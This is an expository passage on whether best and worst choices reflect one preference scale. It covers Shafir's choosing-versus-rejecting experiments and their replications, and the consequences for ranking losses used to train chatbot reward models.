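The strongest support for pooling comes from *The best of times and the worst of times are interchangeable* (Hawkins, Marley and colleagues, 2014). In two experiments, people named the best option in a set, the worst option, or both. One experiment used judgments of area, and the other used preferences for mobile phone features. Area judgments have a correct answer, so a single scale would be unsurprising there. The phone experiment tests whether a single scale also holds for preferences, where people might plausibly have separate reasons for liking and disliking something.

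In both cases, asking people for the best and worst options together didn't change which options they named as best or as worst, compared with asking for only one. Options that people often named as best were rarely the ones they named as worst. This held for individual respondents as well as for the whole group, so it wasn't caused by averaging different people together.

Hawkins and colleagues also recorded how long people took to choose, which allowed a test that most surveys can't offer. They fitted a model in which evidence for each option builds up at a steady rate and the first option to reach a threshold is chosen. The rates have to fit both the choices and the time people took. If best and worst choices use the same information, evidence for an option that builds up quickly when people look for the best should build up slowly when they look for the worst. Versions of the model with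 this inverse relation accounted well for both choices and times, and the researchers concluded that best and worst are opposite ends of one dimension.

Huls and colleagues describe a health experiment that used the same three tasks and came to the opposite conclusion. People with chronic pain chose among programmes to help them manage it. The researchers randomly assigned 156 people to answer only best questions and 155 to answer only worst questions. Best choices implied that information tailored to the patient was worth about £16 a week, while worst choices implied less than £9. Suggestions that fitted the patient's situation were worth about £22 based on best choices and £15 based on worst choices. The other two features showed no clear difference. Best choices were also about 20% more consistent than worst choices.

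A further 517 people answered both questions, and their best choices were about 14% less consistent than those of people who answered only the best question. This contradicts Hawkins and colleagues' finding that the extra question does no harm. The comparison is weaker evidence than the rest because the researchers had recruited the group that answered both questions four months earlier. Two thirds of that group were women, compared with about half of the best-only group. The researchers adjusted for such differences but couldn't rule out others.

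The two sides also use different standards. Hawkins and colleagues asked whether one dimension could account for both kinds of choice. The health researchers asked whether best and worst choices give identical trade-offs in a logit model once the signs are reversed, which is a much stricter test. A respondent with a single scale can fail it, because when both choices come from one impression with Gumbel noise, they can't both follow Luce's formula. With the earlier weights of 4, 2 and 1, a logit fitted to the best choices puts option 1 ahead of option 3 by 1.39 and option 2 ahead of option 3 by 0.69, a ratio of 2. A logit fitted to the same respondent's worst choices gives leads of 1.76 and 0.76, a ratio of 2.3.

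If option 1 differs from option 3 only by a shorter journey, and option 2 differs from option 3 only by a guaranteed seat, the analyst would conclude that the respondent cares relatively more about the journey when choosing the worst option, even though the respondent has only one set of preferences. A distortion of this size can't easily explain why the value of tailored information fell by nearly half in the health experiment. It may well explain smaller gaps, and in large surveys even small gaps are enough for a test to reject pooling. It can't explain the differences between Huls and colleagues' groups in the second choice, because that choice involved only two options.

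### Consistent individuals and different rules

When people's tastes differ, their best and worst choices can appear to conflict, just as their ordinary rankings can look careless. *What are colorectal cancer survivors’ preferences for dietary advice?* reports that best and worst choices implied significantly different values. Some of the contradictions concerned telephone calls and group discussions, probably because some patients want these formats and others dislike them.

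Suppose half the patients give telephone calls a weight of 8 and the other half a weight of 1/8, while everyone gives each of two other formats a weight of 1. Each patient follows Luce's formula for best choices and the inverse formula for worst choices. Telephone calls are then both the most common best choice and the most common worst choice, with 43% in each case. An analyst who assumes that all patients share the same weights would conclude from the best choices that patients like telephone calls and from the worst choices that they don't.

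*Are Best and Worst Choices Inconsistent?* proposes a way to distinguish such variation in taste from real inconsistency and to identify the people who are inconsistent. In its case study, inconsistency may have affected only some respondents. If so, it would be reasonable to pool the best and worst choices of the others, but the usual test gives only one result for the whole sample.

For people whose weights really do change, one possible reason is that they use a different decision rule to choose the worst option than to choose the best. Geržinič, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating decision rule differences between ‘best’ and ‘worst’ choices*, fitted a model that allows any decision rule between two extremes. At one extreme, respondents add up an option's good and bad points, so a low fare can make up for a slow journey. At the other, they count only the features on which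 an option does worse than its rivals.

The rules can give very different answers about which option is worst. Suppose a fast train scores 10 for speed and 0 for price, a cheap one scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 and 4. Adding the scores makes the compromise the worst, with 8 points against 10 for each of the others. Counting shortfalls instead makes it the option people are least likely to remove. The fast train is 10 points behind the cheap one on price and 4 behind the compromise, a total of 14, and the cheap train also has 14. The compromise is 6 points behind the fast train on speed and 6 behind the cheap one on price, a total of 12.

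Geržinič and colleagues found that adding was the more likely rule for best choices, while worst choices tended towards counting shortfalls. If that is right, reversing the sign of the scores would sometimes predict the wrong rejection, even if the analyst had estimated the scores precisely. Psychologists have studied the difference between choosing and rejecting more directly, in experiments with only two options.

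## Choosing and rejecting: Shafir's experiment and its replications

With only two options, choosing one means rejecting the other, so asking people to choose and asking them to reject should reveal the same preference. The best-first and worst-first formulas are equivalent for pairs, so any difference must come from how people judge the options or answer the question.

### The custody problem

In *Choosing versus rejecting*, the psychologist Eldar Shafir (1993) gave American students eight such decisions. In the best-known one, they imagined serving on a jury that had to give one of two divorcing parents sole custody of a child. Parent A had average income, health and working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a relatively stable social life. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but travelled a lot for work, had minor health problems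 and had an extremely active social life.

Shafir called an option like Parent B, with more good and more bad features, enriched, and an option like Parent A impoverished. One group of students decided which parent to award custody to, and the other group decided which parent to deny it to:

| | Awarded custody | Denied custody | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A (impoverished) | 36% | 45% | 81% |
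| Parent B (enriched) | 64% | 55% | 119% |

Denying custody to one parent leaves the child with the other, so 64% of the first group gave the child to Parent B, but only 45% of the second group did. If the instruction made no difference, the share awarding custody to a parent and the share denying it to that parent would add up to 100%, apart from sampling error. For Parent B they add up to 119%, and the extra 19 points are the gap between 64% and 45%. With 170 students, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time.

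In all eight problems, the share of people who chose the enriched option and the share who rejected it added up to more than 100%. But among the seven problems with two options, only the custody problem had majorities both choosing and rejecting it, and the difference between the 55% who denied custody to Parent B and half could easily be due to chance.

### Compatibility and accentuation

Shafir's explanation, called compatibility, is that people look for reasons that suit the task. An option's merits count for more when people are choosing, because they need reasons in its favour, and its faults count for more when they are rejecting, because they need reasons against it.

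Suppose an enriched option has merits worth 5 points and faults worth 4, while the impoverished option has neither, so it scores 0. A person who is choosing might multiply merits by 1.2 and faults by 0.8, which gives the enriched option 6 − 3.2, or 2.8 points. A person who is rejecting might do the reverse, which gives it 4 − 4.8, or −0.8 points. The first person chooses the enriched option and the second rejects it.

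In 1995 Yoav Ganzach reported experiments with the opposite result, in which people favoured the enriched option more when rejecting than when choosing. Douglas Wedell proposed the accentuation hypothesis in 1997 to reconcile the two findings. As Ganzach (2025) recounts in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, Wedell noticed that the enriched options were the more attractive ones in Shafir's problems and the less attractive ones in Ganzach's. Wedell suggested that people feel a greater need to justify a choice than a rejection, and that this magnifies whatever difference they see between the options.

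In the example, the enriched option leads by 1 point overall. Accentuation might increase that lead to 1.5 points when people choose, so they would favour the enriched option more when choosing than when rejecting, as they would under compatibility. If its merits were worth 4 points and its faults 5, accentuation would increase its deficit instead, and people would favour it less when choosing. Under compatibility, they would still favour it more when choosing. The two accounts therefore make opposite predictions about an enriched option that most people dislike.

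One of Shafir's eight original problems fits compatibility but not accentuation, although Ganzach writes that both accounts explain the original results equally well. In this problem, students voted for one of two candidates for president of a town council. The enriched candidate had served honorably as vice president and raised money for a children's hospital, but had also bragged about promiscuity and refused to disclose tax records. Only 21% voted for this candidate. When students were asked whom they would not vote for, 92% rejected the same candidate, leaving 8% in favour, whereas accentuation predicts a share above 21%.

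### Two large replications

Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated the custody problem with thousands of people in several countries. They found a small effect in the opposite direction to Shafir's, according to the summary quoted in FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in an online record of replications. Three of the 28 findings the project covered were reversed, and Ganzach notes that Shafir's had by far the strongest effect of the three.

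Shafir objected that the project had tested only one of the eight problems and hadn't varied the order in which the parents appeared. He also thought some of the parents' features might have changed meaning since the original study.

Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, dealt with the first two objections. They recruited 1,026 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned 514 to choose and 512 to reject. Everyone answered all eight problems in their original wording. The table gives the enriched option's shares in both studies, in per cent:

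| Problem | Chosen, 1993 | Rejected, 1993 | Sum | Chosen, 2021 | Rejected, 2021 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | 64 | 55 | 119 | 54.3 | 47.5 | 101.8 |
| Holiday | 67 | 48 | 115 | 44.4 | 51.4 | 95.8 |
| University course | 75 | 35 | 110 | 54.5 | 40.6 | 95.1 |
| Two lotteries, first pair | 75 | 50 | 125 | 81.7 | 31.3 | 113.0 |
| Two lotteries, second pair | 77 | 40 | 117 | 85.2 | 33.4 | 118.6 |
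| Ice cream | 72 | 45 | 117 | 56.4 | 46.9 | 103.3 |
| Town council | 21 | 92 | 113 | 9.3 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Three lotteries | 61 | 56 | 117 | 68.1 | 43.6 | 111.7 |

Chandrashekar and colleagues concluded that two problems, the ones with two lotteries, had replicated. They counted four as showing no effect and two, the town council and the three lotteries, as showing the opposite effect. Averaged over all eight problems, the difference between choosing and rejecting was −0.01 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 in the original study.

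The result for the three lotteries seems to be a mistake, and the last row of the table corrects it. The 512 people in the rejecting group each rejected two lotteries, one after the other, making 1,024 rejections. The figure in the published table, 21.8%, is the enriched lottery's share of those rejections. Since nobody could reject the same lottery twice, 43.6% of the people rejected it and 56.4% kept it. In the choosing group, 68.1% chose it.

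The published test statistic of 10.0 can be reproduced by pooling the 514 choices with the 1,024 rejections and testing whether the enriched lottery received half of them. But if choosing and rejecting mirrored each other, it would have received only about a third. It received slightly more, 37%, which is the direction Shafir found. Comparing 68.1% with 56.4% directly gives a z statistic of about 3.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With this correction, three of the eight problems replicate and one reverses. The average effect rises to about 0.05, still far below the original 0.38.

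This is also the only problem in which the direction of ranking could matter mathematically, because it has three options. But the mathematics predicts a change in the opposite direction. If we take the choosing group's shares as preference weights, the worst-first formula implies that about 72% of people would keep the enriched lottery, more than the 68.1% who chose it.

### Are people just worse at rejecting?

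Chandrashekar and colleagues also tested accentuation on the seven problems with two options. As Wedell had predicted, the more popular the enriched option was overall, the more people favoured it when choosing rather than rejecting. The town-council candidate, the least popular enriched option, did much better when people rejected than when they chose. The pattern was statistically strong, but it depended mostly on the three problems in which one option was clearly more popular. In the other four, the options were too evenly matched for accentuation to make much difference.

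A greater need for justification is only one possible cause. Chen and Proctor (2017), in *Role of accentuation in the selection/rejection task framing effect*, argued that rejecting is harder than choosing, which leaves people with less attention for telling the options apart. Ganzach illustrates this with a calculation. Suppose 70% of people prefer option A, and everyone asked to choose answers accurately, so 70% choose A. If errors among those asked to reject raise the share rejecting A from 30% to 40%, the shares choosing and rejecting A add up to 110%, even though nobody weighed its features differently.

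Errors of this kind can account for most of the 2021 results. Suppose 24% of the people asked to reject an option named the one they preferred instead, perhaps because they misread the question. If a share p of the choosing group picked the enriched option, the share of the rejecting group that keeps it should be

0.76 × p + 0.24 × (1 − p)

The rate of 24% is the one that fits the seven problems best:

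| Problem | Chose the enriched option | Kept it, predicted | Kept it, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | 54.3% | 52.2% | 52.5% |
| Holiday | 44.4% | 47.1% | 48.6% |
| University course | 54.5% | 52.3% | 59.4% |
| Two lotteries, first pair | 81.7% | 66.5% | 68.8% |
| Two lotteries, second pair | 85.2% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Ice cream | 56.4% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Town council | 9.3% | 28.8% | 29.1% |

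Six of the seven predictions are within about two and a half points. The exception is the university course, where the question was which of two required courses people would leave for later. This is less clearly a rejection, because someone might postpone a course without disliking it.

The calculation can't distinguish misreading from guessing, because the results would be the same if 48% of the rejecting group had answered at random. Either rate is high, but the conditions were unfavourable to careful answering. Ganzach notes that Mechanical Turk workers probably put less effort into such tasks than Shafir's students did. The workers also answered eight problems in a row, whereas each student had seen two or three, separated by unrelated questions.

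After each decision, the participants rated both options from very bad to very good. Chandrashekar and colleagues report that in the town-council problem, the enriched candidate's average rating was 2.03 out of 5 among people who chose and 2.13 among people who rejected. These ratings were almost the same, even though the share favouring this candidate rose from 9% to 29%. The two groups seem to have had similar opinions but expressed them with different reliability. This isn't conclusive, since a person might weigh faults more heavily while rejecting and then return to a balanced view for the ratings.

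The explanation also fits the survey on obesity policies, in which people were less consistent when naming the worse of two options than when naming the better. But it can't account for Shafir's original results. Random errors move shares towards 50%, but the enriched candidate's support moved further from 50%, from 21% when students chose to 8% when they rejected.

### The updated custody problem

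Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, blamed the replications' old materials. Compatibility predicts an effect only if one option has strong merits and faults and the other is neutral. They therefore asked two groups of about 170 people to rate how good or bad various features were in a parent, from −5 to 5. Several features of Parent A that were meant to be neutral were rated clearly positive, so for these raters at least, Parent A was no longer an impoverished option. Average working hours, for example, scored about 2.

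Shafir and Cheek used the ratings to write two new versions of the problem. In the first, all of Parent A's features were close to neutral, while Parent B had three clearly good features and two bad ones. Among 552 participants, 71% of those asked to award custody chose Parent B, and 57% of those asked to deny custody also chose Parent B, a total of 128%. In the second version, they kept the original Parent B and changed only Parent A. The total among 564 participants was 119%, the same as in 1993.

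In a 2025 rejoinder, the replication team replied that the new ratings couldn't show that the features had changed, because the 1993 article hadn't reported any. Shafir and Cheek say the original ratings are lost. The team also objected that the new evidence covered only one of the eight problems and that nobody had fixed in advance how neutral or how extreme a feature had to be. Without such a rule, a defender of compatibility could explain away any failure by saying the materials were unsuitable.

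The last objection is a good reason for future studies to set the thresholds beforehand. It is less damaging to the two new experiments, because Shafir and Cheek picked the features by their ratings and preregistered both studies. Whether the old features had changed since 1993 also matters little for the new results, because the new problems test compatibility directly, whatever caused the earlier failures.

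The first of them is hard to explain by errors alone. If everyone in the second group had answered at random, about 50% would have denied custody to Parent B. In fact 57% did, which is significantly more than half. Misreading would explain this only if about two thirds of the group had misread the question and named the parent they preferred, even though the researchers had excluded people who failed an attention check. Carelessness could raise the figure above half if the minority who preferred Parent A held much firmer views than the majority, but there is no evidence of that.

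Ganzach's commentary doesn't cover these experiments, and its conclusion that none of the studies using Shafir's design supports compatibility over accentuation no longer seems right. But Ganzach usefully suggests treating the two accounts as separate processes that can operate together. Shafir and Cheek take a similar view and report that in their other experiments both processes contributed to the difference, along with simple response errors.

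### A detailed answer with one serious error

None of these experiments used chatbot answers, so what follows is inference. Suppose a labeller compares a short answer that is correct but dull with a detailed, helpful answer that contains one serious error. The detailed answer resembles an enriched option.

If compatibility is right, the labeller will give more weight to the detail when picking the better answer and more weight to the error when rejecting the worse one. A developer who wants to penalise serious errors should then ask labellers which answer is worse.

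Under the accentuation account, asking for the better answer will widen the lead of whichever answer labellers prefer overall. This will help the detailed answer if most labellers like it despite its error. If the error puts most of them off, the same question will hurt the detailed answer, so the developer should use it to penalise the error. In that case the two accounts lead to opposite advice.

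They also have different consequences for the preference weights. In the 2021 problem with the second pair of lotteries, the choosing group's answers give the enriched lottery 5.8 times the weight of the other, and the rejecting group's answers give it twice the weight. The order is the same and only the gap is smaller, so the analyst could correct for the difference with a scale factor. In the first updated custody problem, answers to the award question give the enriched parent 2.4 times the weight of the other parent, but answers to the deny question give the enriched parent only about three quarters of the other's weight. No scale factor can correct this because the order is reversed.

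The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because Shafir's participants saw every fault in a short list, whereas a labeller may have to find the error in a long answer. Asking labellers to remove the worse answer might encourage them to look for errors, which could matter more than how heavily they weigh the errors they already know about. These experiments didn't test that possibility.

A developer could test the two accounts on pairs in which most labellers prefer the short answer. Suppose 30% pick the detailed answer when asked which is better. With the error rate that fits the 2021 data, about 40% would keep the detailed answer, by rejecting the short one, when asked which is worse. Under compatibility, fewer than 30% should keep it. Detecting the rise to 40% would take about 380 labellers in each group, if each judged one pair.

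## Ranking chatbot answers to train a reward model

Labellers may judge chatbot answers differently when they rank the worst first. The training loss, the number that training minimises, may also produce different scores from the same rankings, depending on the direction it assumes. The effect of the loss can be worked out almost completely with mathematics, but finding out how direction affects labellers requires evidence from them. The best-documented ranking task is still the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022.

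### What InstructGPT's labellers did

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A contractor first rated each answer separately for quality, from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. All the answers then appeared on a ranking page. The published screenshot shows places running from "Rank 1 (best)" to "Rank 5 (worst)", with two summaries still in an area marked "To be ranked". The contractor could fill the places in any order, and the instructions encouraged ties between answers of similar quality.

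So the interface did not set a direction, and the paper doesn't report which place labellers filled first. The closest thing to a direction is an instruction in a separate task on toxic text to rank "from best to worst". That phrase could equally describe the layout of the finished list or the order in which labellers worked.

The instructions for the final evaluations also mixed two kinds of question. When two answers were similarly helpful but flawed in different ways, labellers had to decide which was more likely to harm someone and rank it lower. For borderline cases in general, they had to decide which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The first question resembles rejecting an answer and the second resembles choosing one, so a labeller could switch between rejecting and choosing within one ranking.

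The ratings probably made the direction of ranking less important. A labeller who has just rated four answers 6, 5, 3 and 2 can rank them by sorting the ratings, which gives the same order whether they start with the best or the worst.

Any two of these labellers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. If every comparison were equally hard, each labeller would pick the more popular answer about 84% of the time, or at odds of about five to one. The weights 4, 2 and 1 from the earlier examples, which give odds of at most four to one, are therefore on a realistic scale.

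### Two answers at a time

Many projects now avoid long rankings. According to Lambert, the most common method is a scale on which labellers indicate which answer they prefer and how strongly. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) likewise calls two-way comparisons the most popular form of human feedback. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023), a guide partly derived from InstructGPT's, replaces the ranking page with two answers and a slider from 1 to 8, and asks which answer is more helpful. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people used a five-point scale to say which of two answers they would prefer to receive.

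These examples may not represent the largest developers. According to Lambert's textbook, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected the data.

With only two answers, the direction of analysis makes no difference, even if raters also record how strongly they prefer one. Meta's Llama 2, for example, used a loss that required a larger gap between scores when the preference was stronger, but the loss still depended only on the difference between the two scores.

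The wording of the question can still matter. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) points out that developers ask labellers which answer is better, not which is worse. The paper found that reward models separate suitable words from unsuitable ones more or less sharply depending on whether the prompt is framed positively or negatively. It suggests that asking which answer is better may have made the models' scores more sensitive to positive words than to negative ones. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it relies on Shafir's compatibility account, which has a mixed record in replications. Testing it would require training a second reward model on labellers' judgements of which answer is worse.

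If wording does matter, it probably matters most when labellers have only a slight preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated their judgments three days later. They chose the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. Random choices would match half the time. The researchers therefore tested their models only on strong preferences.

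Some projects still collect full rankings. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, labellers score every answer and compare tied answers in pairs. They then assemble a complete ranking and check it against the scores. They don't start from either end of the list, so neither the best-first nor the worst-first formula describes their process.

### The pairwise loss

InstructGPT's reward model learned from pairs even though its labellers ranked whole lists. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. If r is the score that the reward model gives an answer, the loss for one ranking is

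loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × (sum over all pairs of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns a difference between scores into a probability. The loss is small when the model gives the higher-ranked answer in each pair a much higher score.

Ouyang and colleagues processed all the pairs from one prompt together. When they shuffled the pairs into one large dataset instead, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because pairs from the same ranking are closely related. Lambert adds that dividing each prompt's loss by its number of pairs keeps prompts with many answers from dominating the training.

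Now suppose a developer reverses every ranking and trains the model to score how bad an answer is, so that every score changes sign. The old winner of each pair is now the loser. The difference inside σ was r(winner) − r(loser), and it becomes

(−r(old loser)) − (−r(old winner)) = r(old winner) − r(old loser)

The loss on each pair of answers is the same whether the model scores how good the answers are or, with the signs flipped, how bad they are. The total loss is therefore also the same, whatever the ranking and scores. A developer could train a model to score badness, flip the signs afterwards, and get the same reward model apart from the randomness of training.

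### The listwise loss

The listwise loss is minus the logarithm of the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking. With r(1) as the score of the top answer and r(K) as the score of the bottom one, it is

loss = −(sum over k from 1 to K − 1 of log [exp r(k) / (exp r(k) + … + exp r(K))])

Web search researchers called this loss ListMLE in 2008. Lambert describes its use in the reward models behind Starling, an early family of open chatbots. It also appears in listwise versions of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's score is a constant times log(p/q), where p is the probability that the chatbot being trained writes the answer and q is the probability that a fixed reference copy writes it. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) puts these scores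 into the formula above and shows that the result reduces to ordinary DPO when there are only two answers.

With three or more answers, reversing the ranking and the signs gives a different loss:

reversed loss = −(sum over k from 2 to K of log [exp(−r(k)) / (exp(−r(1)) + … + exp(−r(k)))])

If answers 1, 2 and 3 have scores of log 4, log 2 and 0 and are ranked 1-3-2, the listwise loss is −log(20/105), or 1.66, and the reversed loss is −log(24/105), or 1.48. The pairwise loss is 0.58 in either direction.

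The two listwise losses include some answers in more choices than others. In a best-first ranking of A, B, C and D, the bottom answer D is an option in all three choices, while A is an option only in the first. In a worst-first ranking, A is an option in all three and D only in the first. In the pairwise loss, each answer appears in three comparisons regardless of the ranking direction.

### Fitting the same example with each loss

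Suppose labellers' true weights for three answers are 4, 2 and 1, and a developer has so many rankings that their frequencies match one of the two models exactly. Minimising each loss gives these weights:

| Loss | Labellers ranked best-first | Labellers ranked worst-first |
|---|---|---|
| Listwise, best-first | 4 : 2 : 1 | 3.67 : 1.85 : 1 |
| Listwise, worst-first | 3.67 : 1.98 : 1 | 4 : 2 : 1 |
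| Pairwise, all pairs | 4 : 2 : 1 | 4 : 2 : 1 |

Each listwise loss recovers the true weights only when its direction matches the labellers'. The pairwise loss recovers them in both cases because of Luce's axiom. Under this axiom, the odds of picking one answer over another equal the ratio of their weights, whatever else is on offer. In a best-first ranking, the labeller picks the higher-ranked of any two answers while both are still available, so these odds apply. In a worst-first ranking, the labeller instead removes the lower-ranked answer while both are available, and the inverse weights give the same odds. Each answer therefore has the same win rate against each of the others under both procedures, and the pairwise loss uses only these win rates.

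The errors in the listwise weights are fairly small here. The answers keep their order, and the win rates calculated from the wrong weights are less than two percentage points off. The spacing between the answers' scores changes a little more. On a logarithmic scale, answer 2 should be halfway between the other two. The best-first loss puts it 47% of the way up when labellers ranked worst-first, and the worst-first loss puts it 53% of the way up when they ranked best-first.

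The error can be larger when one answer is much worse than the rest. If two good answers each have a weight of 100 and a poor one has a weight of 1, fitting the best-first loss to worst-first rankings gives each good answer a weight of about 76.

The pairwise loss is somewhat less precise because it treats related comparisons as separate. In the example with weights 4, 2 and 1 and best-first labellers, it needs between 1% and 8% more rankings than the correct listwise loss for the same precision, depending on which two answers the developer wants to compare. That seems a small enough increase to accept when nobody knows how the labellers worked.

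### When the pairwise loss stops protecting

The protection depends on having every pair. If a dataset keeps only part of each ranking, the pairwise loss can return different weights for the two directions:

| Pairs kept from each ranking | Labellers ranked best-first | Labellers ranked worst-first |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4 : 2 : 1 | 4 : 2 : 1 |
| Top answer against each of the others | 4 : 2 : 1 | 5.82 : 2.73 : 1 |
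| Bottom answer against each of the others | 5.82 : 2.13 : 1 | 4 : 2 : 1 |
| Top answer against bottom answer | 8 : 2.4 : 1 | 8 : 3.33 : 1 |

If a dataset keeps only the end of the list where the labeller began, the weights are still right, because those pairs come from choices among known alternatives. Keeping only the other end gives wrong weights. In a worst-first ranking, for example, the top answer is the one left after two removals, and Luce's formula doesn't describe the chance of being left over. Keeping only the top and bottom answers gives wrong weights for both best-first and worst-first rankings, and doubles the ratio between the strongest and weakest answers. These errors are much larger than those from using the wrong listwise loss on complete rankings.

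Partial data are common. Lambert describes a recipe, used with the UltraFeedback dataset, that pairs the highest-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. On average, this gives the same weights as pairing the top answer with all the others. Ratings aren't made in best-first or worst-first order, but a developer who applied the recipe to worst-first rankings would get the inflated weights in the second row. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset that looks similar, with an average of 1.05 accepted and 2.32 rejected answers per prompt, but most of its pairs don't record a choice from a list because an expert wrote the accepted answer in 91% of them.

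InstructGPT's rankings were also partial in a sense, because Ouyang and colleagues dropped tied pairs from the training data. Labellers may declare more ties as they finish a ranking, which is near the bottom if they work best-first and near the top if they work worst-first. Dropping these ties would leave fewer comparisons in that part of the ranking, but it wouldn't distort the weights as long as the decision to declare a tie didn't depend on which answer would have won.

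The other requirement is that Luce's axiom holds at every stage. Suppose labellers tire, so that score differences count only half as much in the second decision as in the first. If the true weights are 4, 2 and 1, training with the pairwise loss gives weights of about 3.16, 1.65 and 1 from best-first rankings, and 3.16, 1.92 and 1 from worst-first rankings. In both cases the learned weights are closer together than the true ones, and the middle answer's weight depends on the direction of ranking.

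Some violations of the axiom don't have this effect. If labellers have different tastes but each follows Luce's formula, their combined choices violate the axiom. But each labeller's win rates are the same in both directions, so the combined win rates are too. The pairwise loss therefore gives the same weights in both directions, although these weights don't describe any individual labeller.

The weights can also be independent of direction and still be misleading. If labellers follow the reversible Mallows-Bradley-Terry model with true weights of 4, 2 and 1, the pairwise loss gives weights of about 6, 2.5 and 1 whether they rank best-first or worst-first. The gaps are too wide because labellers in this model start again whenever their comparisons conflict, which discards many of the comparisons that a weaker answer won.

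### Recent listwise methods

Developers have a reason to use whole lists, since a long ranking contains more information than one pair. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, compared several losses for DPO-style training. For each prompt, a chatbot wrote ten answers and a reward model ranked them. After three rounds of training, the researchers tested the chatbots on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which an automatic judge compares a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model. The table gives the percentage of wins, adjusted for the length of the answers:

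| Loss | Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | Mistral (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| One preferred and one rejected answer | 41.4 | 36.4 |
| Best answer against the rest | 43.4 | 38.4 |
| All pairs | 43.8 | 40.3 |
| Listwise, best-first | 49.8 | 38.0 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that listwise methods generally do better, but they count the all-pairs loss, which they call LambdaRank, as listwise. As they write it, this loss is a sum over pairs and has the same symmetry as InstructGPT's loss. Of the two losses that use the whole list, the best-first one did clearly better with Gemma and the all-pairs one did better with Mistral. The published comparison has no error bars, so it gives little reason to abandon the symmetric loss.

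In this experiment, the reward model scored each answer separately and a program sorted the scores, so nobody picked the answers in best-first or worst-first order. The best-first loss was the conventional choice, but a worst-first loss would have been equally valid. Jin and colleagues didn't include one, although Tran and colleagues had found that a worst-first loss worked slightly better for ranking web pages.

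Wu and colleagues deal with rankings that contain mistakes. They mention inconsistent labellers, near-ties and noisy reward models as possible causes. Their method assumes that an adversary may replace a share ρ of the probability on each observed ranking with any other ranking, and it trains against the most damaging replacement:

robust loss = (1 − ρ) × loss(observed ranking) + ρ × loss(worst possible ranking)

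Wu and colleagues prove that the worst possible ranking is always the model's own ranking reversed, with the lowest score first. Finding it therefore takes a single sort, not a search through every possible order, of which nine answers have 362,880. In their experiments, the method helped most when the errors were severe and affected the top of the list, and it did little harm when the labels were clean.

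This method can increase the error from ranking in the wrong direction. For weights 4, 2 and 1, the total variation distance between the two directions is 0.076, so setting ρ to 0.076 is just enough to cover the difference. But fitting the robust best-first loss to worst-first rankings with this ρ gives weights of about 2.62 : 1.67 : 1, which are further from the truth than the 3.67 : 1.85 : 1 from the ordinary listwise loss. The robust method pulls all the scores together to guard against the most harmful error, a complete reversal, whereas a change of direction shifts the frequencies in a specific and much milder way. The method still keeps the answers in the right order, which may partly explain why it also maintains performance on clean labels.

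The direction of ranking can matter even when labellers compare only two answers at a time, because a training loss can rank their preferences by strength. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses a ranking loss to teach reward models how strong preferences are, and tests it on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers. Measuring strength by agreement among the four raised accuracy on a standard test of reward models by 3.0 percentage points over the usual pairwise loss. Using the labellers' own statements that a preference was clear or slight raised it by only 0.6 points, which could easily have been due to chance. If a loss of this kind uses the Plackett-Luce formula, ranking preferences from strongest to weakest will give different results from ranking them from weakest to strongest.

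Choosing better pairs also gets more from each judgment. In simulations with 100 items, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos selected each new pair according to earlier results, roughly as a chess tournament matches players with similar records. Their method used fewer than 2,500 comparisons, and random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better. The simulated judges followed a fixed formula, so the gain might be smaller with real labellers. The method avoids the choice between best-first and worst-first formulas because each judgment involves only two items.

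### Do the labels measure preferences?

No loss function can correct a label that depends on how the developer asked for it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should check whether labels reflect real preferences before working on better ways to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of label. The first comes from people who have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it. The second comes from people who form a preference on the spot, based on whatever stands out. The third results from a faulty question or interface, and only the fourth expresses a genuine preference.

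To tell these apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether people give the same judgment at different times, under equivalent wordings and in different presentation orders, and whether different groups understand terms such as "helpful" the same way. In two existing datasets, they found that inconsistency skewed the labels instead of averaging out. Removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing people at random would also change some closely divided verdicts, so inconsistency may not account for the whole 18.6%.

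Their argument bears on the direction of ranking because a random utility model treats all variation as noise around a fixed score. That is reasonable if a labeller prefers answer A in 75% of comparable situations. But if most of the other 25% are cases where the question asked for the worse answer, the variation comes from the wording, and a reward model trained on the mixture will partly learn the effects of that wording. Asking for the best and asking for the worst count as equivalent wordings for these checks, so a developer could add the check to an existing project by reversing the question for a random tenth of the pairs.

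### The missing experiment

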